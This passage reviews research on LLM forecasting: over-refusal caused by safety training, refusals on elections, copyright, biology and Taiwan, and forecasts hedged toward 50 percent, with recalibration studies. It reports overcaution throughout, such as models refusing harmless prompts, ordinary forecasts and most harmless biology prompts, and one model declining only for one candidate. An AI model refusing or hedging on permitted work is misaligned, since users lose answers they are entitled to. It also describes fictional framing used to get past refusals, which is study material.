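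Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, traced over-refusal to the way training changes a model's weights. Each training step makes a refusal a likelier reply to a harmful prompt, x. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the step also changes the probability that it will refuse some other prompt, x′. To a first approximation,

change in P(refusal given x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

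K measures how much the model's replies to the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. To compute it, the researchers take a gradient for each prompt, which measures how much the model's output would shift if each weight changed slightly, and multiply the two gradients. If K is large, learning to refuse x also makes the model more likely to refuse x′. If K is close to zero, training on x hardly changes the reply to x′.

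The researchers estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts with alarming wording, and 25 ordinary ones. K between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones with alarming wording was high throughout training. The model never learned to tell these two groups apart during fine-tuning, so learning to refuse each harmful prompt also pushed it toward refusing the harmless prompts with alarming wording.

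Three small open models were trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but their refusals of harmless lookalikes rose above 20 percent. The refusal rate on harmless prompts depends heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-7B answered 87 percent of them in one collection and only 34 percent in another. Training also affected ordinary requests, at least for a while. Partway through, the smallest model assigned about a 10 percent probability to refusing a prompt about how hurricanes form.

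Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, gave four finished assistants further preference training with varying numbers of safety examples, each pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one that the model itself had produced. With up to about 6,500 examples, three of the four refused harmless prompts about as often as before, but the fourth, Llama-3.1-70B, was refusing more than 20 percent of them by about 4,000 examples. When the team trained two of the models on much larger sets, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35 percent of a broad collection of harmless prompts and up to 70 percent of a harder subset with 50,000 examples, while Qwen-2.5-72B hardly changed even with 100,000. The larger sets included unlabeled material from other sources, so quantity was not the only thing that changed. The team could not explain why the two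 model families reacted so differently.

The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, started from base models so that no earlier safety training could interfere. They fine-tuned each model on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and rewrote the safety replies in several ways. Some versions kept both the stock apology ("I can't help with that") and the explanation that usually follows it, and others kept only one. The table shows the share of prompts that two of the models answered after fine-tuning.

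| Safety replies used in training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Mistral-7B: harmless | Mistral-7B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and explanation | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Apology only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the request | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

The harmless prompts here again contain alarming words. With the usual form of reply (top row), Llama-3.1-8B refused most of them. Without the apology, it answered nearly twice as many, and the share of harmful prompts it answered rose by a few percentage points. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase teaches a model to react to surface wording, whereas an explanation links the refusal to what is wrong with the request.

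Over-refusal can be at least partly repaired. Lu and colleagues propose adding a training stage, before the safety training, that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart. This raised the share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered in the hardest collection from 34 to 71 percent, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 95 to 94 percent. An automated judge slightly favored the answers of the model with standard training, choosing the repaired model's answers 46 percent of the time.

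These controlled experiments establish that safety training can make models refuse harmless requests, but none of them included forecasting questions. Nobody has measured whether asking for the probability of a coup is close, in the sense of K, to asking for help with one.

### ChatGPT and the events of 2022

Forecasters noticed refusals early. In mid-2023, Pham and Cunningham ran an experiment on ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, so neither model had been trained on the events of 2022. Two research assistants put each question to each model 50 times, for 100 trials per prompt. Some prompts asked directly for a prediction, and others asked for a story, set after the event, in which a character mentions the outcome.

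When asked directly who would win the four acting awards at the 2022 Oscars, ChatGPT-4 often avoided choosing a single winner. It picked no one in 40 percent of trials for best actress, 43 percent for best supporting actress and almost half for best actor, and in other trials it named several nominees. The table shows how often it named the actual winner.

| Award | Asked directly | Asked for fiction |
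|---|---|---|
| Best actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best supporting actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best supporting actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best picture | 2% | 18% |

Fewer refusals explain only part of the improvement. In the best actress category, about 60 of the 100 direct trials produced a pick, and 13 of those were right, or 22 percent. Even with refusals excluded, asking for fiction roughly doubled the success rate. The near-unanimous answers in other categories are harder to interpret. Asking one question 100 times measures how consistently a model answers it, and there were only five awards, so the experiment could not measure calibration. A trace of later news in the training data would also make the answers near-unanimous. Pham and Cunningham checked for leaks by asking about basketball results, lottery numbers and box-office rankings from 2022, and the models failed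 on all of them. That makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the Oscar winners got far more coverage than a lottery draw.

Both models refused every direct request to predict inflation and unemployment. They did give figures when writing fiction, but the accuracy depended on which character was speaking. Figures from an unnamed economist were mostly wrong. When the speaker was the chair of the Federal Reserve, ChatGPT-4's answers varied enough to include the true unemployment rates, and its inflation figures were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. For October 2021, a month after the training data ended, the middle 90 percent of its inflation figures ran from 2.5 to 6.25 percent. A range that wide often contains the right answer but is not much use as a forecast. Adding the news that Russia had invaded Ukraine made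 the predictions worse.

Pham and Cunningham suspected that the refusals came from OpenAI's usage rules, which barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice without professional review, automated high-stakes decisions, and help with real-money gambling. Forecasting broke none of these rules, but the researchers thought the blanket refusal to forecast the economy might mean that economic predictions came closer to breaking them.

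They had no evidence from inside the company, and the refusals have another plausible explanation. Developers also train models not to invent facts, and a request for monthly inflation figures past the end of the training data looks like a request for data the model doesn't have. An Oscar question that lists five nominees at least gives the model options to choose from. Asking for fiction would get around either obstacle, because a story isn't advice and isn't presented as true, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

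### Direct questions to later models

If training suppresses forecasting ability that a fictional prompt can recover, fictional prompts should also improve newer models' forecasts. Janna Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested this with 12 models. Lu, who was not part of the over-refusal study above, gave them 334 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus about events after their training data ended, along with summaries of news articles from before each question closed. She asked for probabilities directly and then through a fictional conversation between two well-known forecasters, set on the day the answer became known, with the same news both times. Each model answered five times, and the scores below use the median answer.

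| Model | Brier score, direct | Brier score, fiction |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the 12 models scored better with direct questions than with the fictional framing. Qwen3-235B was the exception, but the difference was well within measurement error, and GPT-4o's difference was also too small to mean much. On a second set of 130 questions, 10 of the 12 did better with direct questions. Under the fictional framing, DeepSeek-v3 did worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent. The two Claude models gave about 50 percent to events that happened 80 percent of the time, so a researcher who used stories to get around their caution would have made them far more cautious.

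Lu's results give little support to the idea that fictional prompts bring out forecasting ability that these models otherwise hide. They don't rule out the narrower conjecture that usage rules made ChatGPT refuse in 2023, because Lu tested different models, which generally answered when asked. More than 80 of her questions were about economics and finance, including inflation and unemployment, the topics on which ChatGPT had refused every direct request. On those economics and finance questions, o3's Brier score was 0.135, the same as its overall score. Differences between the two experiments could also matter, since Lu supplied recent news and asked for probabilities, whereas ChatGPT had to name a winner or a figure from memory.

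The only refusals Lu reported came from two DeepSeek models, which left nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan unanswered. She attributes this to censorship in the company's official API. Chinese regulations require providers to restrict content that threatens national unity, so this looks like a compliance constraint rather than ordinary safety training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found a similar pattern by changing only the country in a political request. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. The gap also appeared in models whose weights anyone can download, which suggests that some of the restriction may be in the weights and would persist outside the company's service. But Liu and colleagues studied requests for political assistance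 rather than forecasts, and they could not separate the effect of regulation from that of training data or other choices by the developers.

Nine questions are a small part of Lu's set, so leaving them out barely changes an average score, but they may be the only ones that matter to an analyst assessing the risk of war over Taiwan.

### The 2024 election

During election campaigns, some companies restricted their chatbots far more than others. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of chatbots, found that Gemini answered only 2 percent of election prompts. ChatGPT answered most of them, but some of its answers were wrong, including a claim that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory.

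*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined how such refusals affect a comparison of forecasts. Its data came from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which queried about a dozen model setups almost daily through the campaign. One recurring question asked the models to predict what percentage of voters in the exit polls would view Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favorably.

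Parikh and colleagues excluded GPT-4, the version of Gemini 1.0 Pro without internet access and a Google Search baseline from the analysis for both candidates, because these declined or gave answers that the researchers couldn't convert into percentages. They excluded Claude 3 Haiku only for Harris. It declined to predict her ratings, saying that it avoided partisan predictions, but gave figures for Trump. The researchers suspect that the companies had deliberately built in election safeguards. A rule against election predictions wouldn't explain why Claude 3 Haiku declined only for Harris.

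All nine setups that answered overestimated Harris's popularity. The median prediction was about 60 percent favorable, 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80 percent. The errors for Trump were smaller. The models put him 5 to 8 points below two of the polls and above the other three, by 10 to 15 points at most. Internet access did not reliably improve the predictions.

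The polls are an imperfect comparison because they ran between July and October and sampled adults or registered and likely voters, while the models were predicting the answers of people who had voted in November. These differences could account for a few points of error, but hardly for more than twenty. The models also predicted shares of the electorate rather than probabilities of an event, so the errors show bias in the models' estimates of public opinion but do not measure calibration.

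Selective refusal makes this limited comparison less reliable. Parikh and colleagues point out that the models that answered may be the ones most willing to give confident numbers. If so, their average error would exaggerate how badly models in general track opinion. A model that refuses might also have forecast well. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused without internet access, but the version with access answered, and its estimates for Harris were among the closest to the polls. Claude 3 Haiku appears only in the results for Trump, so the two candidates' results come from different groups of models, which could explain part of the gap between them.

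### Refusals for copyright

Models can refuse a question because of copyright, not only because it is dangerous or political. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The questions covered arithmetic, spatial puzzles, unknowable facts and the exact wording of well-known books. Most of the refusals were on questions about wording, and in most of those the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text, even though the question asked for a single word.

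The researchers counted any reply without a usable answer as a refusal. They replaced it with a random choice at 25 percent confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 with four options. This removes the reward for skipping hard questions, but five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875 and would have improved their average by refusing every question.

| Model | Questions refused | Brier score |
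|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 3.8% | 0.117 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 18.7% | 0.133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5% | 0.227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0.367 |

Refusing and being badly calibrated were separate faults in these results. GPT-5 Nano refused more often than any other model and still had a good score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never refused and had the worst score, because it was often highly confident in wrong answers. The Claude and Gemini 3.x models almost never refused. They gave uncertain answers a lower confidence, which gives the user more information than a refusal.

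The questions had fixed answers, so these rates do not directly apply to forecasts. In a 2025 study of forecasts, Schoenegger and colleagues found refusal rates of 0.76 to 4.32 percent. Such rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. In the benchmark OptimismBench, for example, an answer of exactly 50 percent counts as one.

### Models in 2026

The election restrictions of 2024 are largely gone. In October 2026 Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, told ten chatbots to read the polls and betting markets and name the winners of the US midterm elections without hedging. All ten picked the Democrats for both houses of Congress. When he took the polls away, six of them switched to the Republicans for the Senate. This was one writer's informal test, and he asked for winners rather than probabilities, but it would have revealed a blanket refusal. By then the complaint was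 that chatbots answered too readily. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that they were getting voting facts wrong and even recommending candidates.

Refusal rates for forecasts of deaths, wars and market moves in late 2026 are hard to find, so the best available evidence comes from related tasks. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages and counted only explicit refusals with no useful content. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent of the time, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on military law and rules of engagement and reported refusal rates of at most 1.7 percent. The refusals tended to be on the gravest questions, such as when troops may open fire.

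Biology is the main exception. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models research prompts sorted by risk. In the harmless group, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 percent, although the group contained only 12 prompts, each repeated five times. Mistral Large 3 refused almost nothing in any group. One change to how the prompts were presented raised Amazon Nova Pro's overall refusal rate from 0.6 to 86.7 percent. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes a similar problem in a stronger model. On every benchmark where Fable 5 refused a noticeable share of questions, it had the lowest raw accuracy of four models but the highest accuracy on the questions it answered. On one medical exam, all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions Fable 5 missed.

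These refusals do not always increase as models improve. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models answered all 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1 percent. The results show that a model can work on biology without refusing, but not that Anthropic fixed the problem between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, because the prompts differ from those in the other biology tests. Someone who wants probabilities for the next pandemic should probably try more than one model.

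Some refusals also reflect a model's limits. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often when a correct answer was harder to produce, sometimes citing the year of the event as the reason. None of the models refused when asked to check a proposed answer. In most forecasting tournaments, forecasters are similarly given an outcome and asked how likely it is, which may be one reason organizers see few refusals. People who ask a chatbot open questions may see more.

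Refusal is now a small problem for ordinary forecasting questions. The highest refusal rate in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues was 4.32 percent. If a model with o3's Brier score of 0.135 refused that often, and each refusal were scored as a forecast of 50 percent, its average score would worsen by 0.005, about half the standard error of o3's score. The loss is much greater on topics that a model often refuses, such as Taiwan for Chinese models and biology for some Claude models.

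When a model declines to give a forecast, the user knows that the number is missing and can ask another model. Recalibration cannot supply a missing forecast. It may repair a badly calibrated one, but the user cannot tell from the number alone that it needs correcting.

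## Forecasts pulled toward 50 percent

A model that gives an event a 60 percent chance may have weak evidence, or it may have strong evidence and report a probability too close to 50 percent. Only the second is hedging, and researchers can't tell which it is from a single forecast. They need many forecasts with known outcomes to detect it.

### The evidence from 2024

Halawi and colleagues built a forecasting system around two versions of GPT-4. It searched for news on each question, summarized the most relevant articles and combined six forecasts into one. On 914 test questions, its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowds on the forecasting platforms.

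Halawi and colleagues examined the system's forecasts on a separate validation set of 840 questions. When the crowd's forecast lay between 30 and 70 percent, the system beat it, with a Brier score of 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246. On questions where the crowd was within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, the system's Brier score was 0.04 worse than the crowd's, even though its accuracy (the share of its forecasts on the right side of 50 percent) was 7 percent higher. The system also rarely gave low probabilities. A forecaster whose probabilities are usually on the right side of 50 percent but too close to it would produce this pattern. Halawi and colleagues hypothesized that safety training had taught the model to hedge.

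The accuracy figure is hard to reconcile with a well-calibrated crowd. When such a crowd gives 95 percent or more, it is right at least 95 percent of the time, so nobody can be right 7 percent more often. The choice of questions may explain the figure. The validation questions had all resolved before June 2023, and the newer GPT-4 version's training data ran to April 2023, so that data may have included some of the outcomes. Where the crowd was undecided, the system's lead was 0.047 on the validation questions but only 0.002 on the test questions, which opened after the training data ended. Some of the hedged forecasts on the validation set may therefore reflect partial recall of the outcomes.

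Halawi and colleagues also did not test the proposed cause. All 14 language models in their study were instruction-tuned. They evaluated no base models and no version of GPT-4 from before its safety training.

### Other sources of caution in the same system

Several features of the system would have produced cautious forecasts even without safety training. One is averaging, which pulls forecasts away from 0 and 100 percent for the reasons given earlier for human crowds. The system used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme forecasts before averaging, but this only reduces the effect. Forecasts of 1, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 percent average about 6 percent, and dropping the highest and lowest only brings the average down to 4 percent.

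The developers also deliberately trained the system to be cautious. Three of the six forecasts came from a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on model forecasts that had beaten the crowd's. The developers worried that this selection would make the copy overconfident, so they discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and trained the copy on the average of the model's forecast and the crowd's. If the crowd gave 10 percent to an event that did not happen and the model gave 2 percent, the copy was trained to answer 6 percent. If the crowd gave such an event 2 percent, only a forecast below 2 percent could enter the training data, so a model that seldom went that low supplied few examples of very low forecasts.

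The instructions may also have affected the forecasts. The best prompt ended with instructions to check for over- or underconfidence and consider base rates. Halawi and colleagues used a simpler prompt to test the models without news. Because some models refused to answer, perhaps because of safety training, they demanded a number "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES". They also told models that couldn't answer to give the base rate. With a prompt like this, what would have been a refusal is recorded as a bland forecast.

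Software can also pull forecasts toward 50 percent. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that in early runs without a running summary of its evidence, the model Kimi K2.5 submitted forecasts on only 6.2 percent of market questions. The program recorded a forecast of 50 percent for each failed run. It also limits submitted forecasts to between 2 and 98 percent. A researcher who saw only the final numbers could mistake the effect of either rule for hedging by the model.

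Missing information is another explanation for forecasts near 50 percent. Halawi and colleagues' system improved as it found more relevant articles, and it fell further behind the crowd as questions neared their end. They suspected that it kept hedging as the evidence became decisive. But people in the crowd could have seen a decisive report that the system's search missed, in which case the system was not hedging but was right to be cautious.

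### Why recalibration did not help

Halawi and colleagues tried two standard ways to correct the system's forecasts. Binning sorts past forecasts into ranges and replaces each new forecast with the frequency observed in its range. Isotonic regression fits the ranges to the data and preserves order, so a higher forecast never gets a lower corrected value than a lower forecast does. Neither improved the forecasts, because the system was already well calibrated. The small remaining error was mostly underconfidence, since events with forecasts near 0 percent happened slightly less often than forecast and events with forecasts near 100 percent happened slightly more often.

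This counts against the simplest version of the safety hypothesis. If training had pulled every forecast toward 50 percent by a consistent rule, turning 5 percent into 15 and 95 into 85, events with a forecast of 15 percent would have happened only 5 percent of the time. Binning the forecasts would have revealed and corrected this difference.

A pull toward 50 percent that affects only some forecasts could go undetected. Suppose the system gives 15 percent to 100 events, of which 50 have a true chance of 3 percent and the other 50 a true chance of 27 percent. About 15 will happen, so the forecasts are calibrated, but they lack resolution because they don't distinguish the two groups. No correction based only on the 15 percent forecast can separate them. Safety training might cause this by making the model hedge on some subjects and not others, but so would an inability to tell which events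 belong in which group. A flexible correction fitted to a few hundred questions might also pick up enough noise to cancel a small real gain.

### GPT-4 in a live tournament

The idea that training pulls forecasts toward 50 percent is slightly older than the system. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and drew 843 participants. They scored it on the 23 yes-or-no questions, about events such as a strike by American car workers and the landing of an Indian spacecraft on the Moon. They gave GPT-4 the background text from the site, prompted it to act as a superforecaster, and used its first forecast for each question. They compared these forecasts with the crowd's median from the same day.

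GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the crowd. Its score was not significantly different from the 0.25 that a constant 50 percent forecast would get (p = 0.23). GPT-4's forecasts all leaned one way or the other, with 16 of the 23 on the right side of 50 percent, compared with 22 for the crowd. The seven on the wrong side accounted for much of its Brier score.

Schoenegger and Park then tested whether training on human feedback had pulled GPT-4's forecasts toward 50 percent. The forecasts were typically about 21 points away from 50 percent, compared with 29 for the crowd. The difference was not significant (p = 0.47), and they concluded that their data did not support the idea. But with 23 questions, they could easily have missed a moderate pull. Even a clear difference would not have shown that the training was responsible, because a model working from a page of background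 should be less confident than a crowd that reads the news.

### Thirty-eight ways to ask

If a model's stated forecasts are less confident than its internal estimates, a better prompt might narrow the gap. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Every model answered the same 100 questions from ForecastBench, all of which resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0 and 100 percent, and the other 37 added an instruction or changed the wording.

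Refusals were uncommon. GPT-4o failed to give a forecast 4.32 percent of the time, Haiku 3.16 percent, Sonnet 2.79 percent and Llama 0.76 percent. More than a third of the missing forecasts came from a single prompt, which told the models to abstain if they thought they couldn't forecast the question. Without that prompt, the overall rate falls from 2.8 percent to about 1.8.

Under the control prompt, the models' forecasts were on average only 13.4 percentage points from 50 percent. Their Brier scores across all prompts ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. Some of this closeness to 50 percent was clearly appropriate for the questions. Forecasts were closest to 50 percent on questions drawn from economic, financial and weather data, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week, and further from it on questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and Wikipedia.

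To see what a bolder forecast gains or loses, let d be its distance from 50 percent. Its Brier score is

0.25 + d² − d if it is on the right side of 50 percent, and

0.25 + d² + d if it is on the wrong side.

The d² term worsens the score whichever way the forecast leans. The other term improves the score if the forecast leans in the right direction and worsens it otherwise. A prompt that makes forecasts bolder therefore improves the score only if the gain from the second term grows by more than d² does. The table splits the change in score for five of the prompts into these two terms. The two middle columns are approximate because they are based on the means and standard deviations that Schoenegger and colleagues published.

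| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in cost | Change in credit | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 points | – | – | – |
| Beware of overconfidence | 13.7 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Think in frequencies | 15.2 | +0.010 | +0.024 | −0.014 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 | +0.017 | +0.028 | −0.011 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 17.5 | +0.015 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
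| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.027 | −0.003 | +0.030 |

The warning against overconfidence had almost no effect, which suggests that a cautious sentence in a prompt is not enough to cause hedging. The last two prompts pushed forecasts well away from 50 percent and made them worse by about 0.03. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, only these two of the 37 changes had a significant effect. A simpler analysis also found small gains from three prompts, two of which directed the models to base rates or frequencies.

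The Bayesian prompt produced the forecasts farthest from 50 percent, but the credit for direction did not grow, so the extra movement was in the wrong direction about as often as the right one. If the models' usual forecasts had understated stronger and better-founded estimates, the bolder forecasts should have received more credit. Step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts almost as far from 50 percent as the prompt to propose, evaluate and select did, but it also increased the credit, presumably because working through the question improved the estimates. Moving a forecast away from 50 percent therefore doesn't in itself make it better or worse.

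The same arithmetic roughly shows whether the control forecasts were too close to 50 percent overall. If their Brier score was about 0.22, close to the average for all prompts, their average credit was about 0.07 and their average penalty 0.036. Multiplying every forecast's distance from 50 percent by k multiplies the credit by k and the penalty by k², so the best k is 0.07 / (2 × 0.036), or slightly below 1. This means the forecasts were already about as far from 50 percent as the outcomes justified. The models had no news to work from, so their forecasts are consistent with real uncertainty, but models with better information might still forecast too close to 50 percent.

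In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts, including the two that Halawi and colleagues had used for their baseline tests, and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts significantly improved the forecasts after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. One prompt, written by superforecasters, instructed the models to state odds and then revise them under several hypothetical conditions. It worsened the score by 0.023.

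### Platt scaling

A prompt changes the model's reasoning along with its boldness. A formula applied to the finished number changes only the boldness, so it gives a cleaner test of hedging. The usual choice is Platt scaling, a form of recalibration named after John Platt, who published it in 1999. It works like this for a forecast of 70 percent:

1. Convert the probability to odds: 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33.
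2. Take the natural logarithm, which gives the log-odds: ln 2.33 = 0.85. Log-odds are zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below.
3. Multiply by a slope a and add a constant b. With a = √3 (about 1.73) and b = 0, the result is 1.47.
4. Convert back: e^1.47 is 4.34, and 4.34 / 5.34 is 81 percent.

With these settings, 30 percent becomes 19, 70 percent becomes 81, 97 percent becomes 99.8, and 50 percent stays the same. Moving a forecast from 70 to 81 percent improves it if events that the model puts at 70 percent happen more than about 76 percent of the time. If they happen 70 percent of the time, the change worsens the expected Brier score by 0.013.

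Researchers usually fit a and b to past forecasts by finding the values that would have given the best log score. A slope above 1 means the past forecasts were too close to 50 percent, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme. The constant b corrects a general lean toward yes or no. When b is zero, the formula is the same one used to extremize the forecasts of human crowds. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot make a forecaster better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A slope above 1 also makes any forecast on the wrong side of 50 percent worse.

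### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), at an AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, made the strongest case for stretching in *AIA Forecaster*. Their system runs ten agents that search the news independently, usually with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model. A supervising agent investigates their disagreements, and Platt scaling with a slope of √3 produces the final forecast. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the complete system scored 0.1076 and the median superforecaster 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of correction methods, the same stretch improved the uncorrected forecasts' score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

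Alur and colleagues describe language models as too cautious. They think this likely comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they did not test that explanation. They also report that changing the prompt mostly failed to fix the problem.

The paper gives two extracts from o3's reasoning as examples of hedging. The first question was whether an index of American corporate bonds would gain over a month. The model noted that such gains had occurred about 61 percent of the time and cut its initial estimate from 62 percent to 60. The index rose. A forecast that close to the historical rate looks more like ordinary uncertainty than hedging. The second question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for 50 meters freestyle a month later. The model gave the record a better than 99 percent chance of lasting through a random week, listed some risks,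 and then lowered its forecast from 98 to 97 percent "to hedge" them. That was a deliberate step toward 50 percent, but the month included the Paris Olympics, where the record could have been broken. The record stood, and the change raised the Brier score by only 0.0005.

The improvement from stretching is evidence that the combined forecasts were underconfident, but safety training need not be the cause. When Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the superforecasters, the best slope in hindsight was 1.72, so human forecasts also benefited. The best slope for their own system was 2.27. That difference is the most suggestive result in the paper, because ten overlapping runs of one model ought to need less stretching than a group of people. But the 2.27 was chosen after the outcomes were known, for one system on one set of questions. When they fitted the correction on the older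 questions from Halawi and colleagues instead, the gain was only a little over half as large.

Traders on prediction markets show a similar pattern. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fitted slopes to market prices and found an average slope of 1.45 for political contracts on Polymarket. It estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before its outcome has about an 83 percent chance of paying out. Across all subjects, slopes rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. These prices come from people with money at stake, so a slope above 1 is not by itself proof of an effect from safety training.

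### Results from 2026

Later attempts to correct model forecasts have had mixed results. The most direct follow-up, which comes partly from the same laboratory, is *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-5.1 with a news search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The √3 stretch worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Averaging ten runs improved it to 0.1417, even though averaging tends to pull forecasts toward the middle.

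The two studies' results may differ because Alur and colleagues stretched a combination of ten runs, in which much of the random error had canceled out, while Yuan and colleagues stretched one run per question, which magnified its errors. Yuan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that each event would not happen. The two answers should add up to 100 percent, but stretching them increased the squared error in that sum by 61 percent. Lowering every forecast slightly toward zero improved the score to 0.1498, so the forecasts were, if anything, somewhat too high, which is a different fault from being too close to 50 percent. The results may also differ because GPT-5.1 hedges less than o3, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

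Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, asked several models directly for probabilities on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and found that the forecasts were overconfident rather than hedged toward 50 percent. They fitted a version of Platt scaling that uses the probability itself instead of its log-odds. The table compares their results with those of the two Bridgewater studies.

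| Forecasts | Correction | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ten runs averaged | Fixed stretch, slope √3 | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| GPT-5.1, one run | Fixed stretch, slope √3 | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Fitted to earlier questions | 0.146 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fitted to earlier questions | 0.158 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-32B, questions from Kalshi | Fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.238 | 0.251 |

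Such corrections are fragile. In the last row, the one that had helped Qwen3-32B on one set of questions made its forecasts worse on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found small gains for Kimi K2.5, and slightly larger ones when the correction could vary by question source, so a single slope for all subjects is probably too crude.

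Newer models can also give inaccurate probabilities far from 50 percent. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored worse when judging scientific evidence than a constant answer of 50 percent would have. The base rate was 50 percent, but the models' probabilities were away from it and clustered on a few values. Telling the models to start from 50 percent modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at separating true cases from false ones. The task was not forecasting, but the results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to give probabilities near 50 percent.

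A training experiment provides some evidence for the shortage of low probabilities that first prompted the safety hypothesis. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of a model with rewards based on different proper scoring rules. The trained copies used low probabilities much more often than the starting model and had better Brier scores, so the starting model had evidently used them too seldom. Safety training could be the reason, but so could the lack of any earlier reward for accurate probabilities.

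### Separating trained hedging from honest uncertainty

The decisive test is the comparison described earlier between two versions of a model that differ only in safety training. Both would forecast the same events from the same articles, with one forecast per question and no averaging. Suppose the version without safety training gives 90 percent to one group of events and 60 percent to another, and the events happen at those rates. If safety training adds hedging, the other version might give the same groups 75 and 55 percent. It would still rank them correctly, and Platt scaling with a slope of 2 would turn its answers back into 90 and 60. Hedging caused by safety training would therefore raise the slope from about 1 to well above 1 while leaving the order of the forecasts unchanged.

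If a model forecasts 75 percent because its evidence supports no higher number, those events will happen 75 percent of the time, with or without safety training. Stretching the forecast to 90 percent would add 0.0225 to the expected Brier score. If the safety-trained version scored worse even after recalibration, the training would have damaged its resolution, which no recalibration formula can repair.

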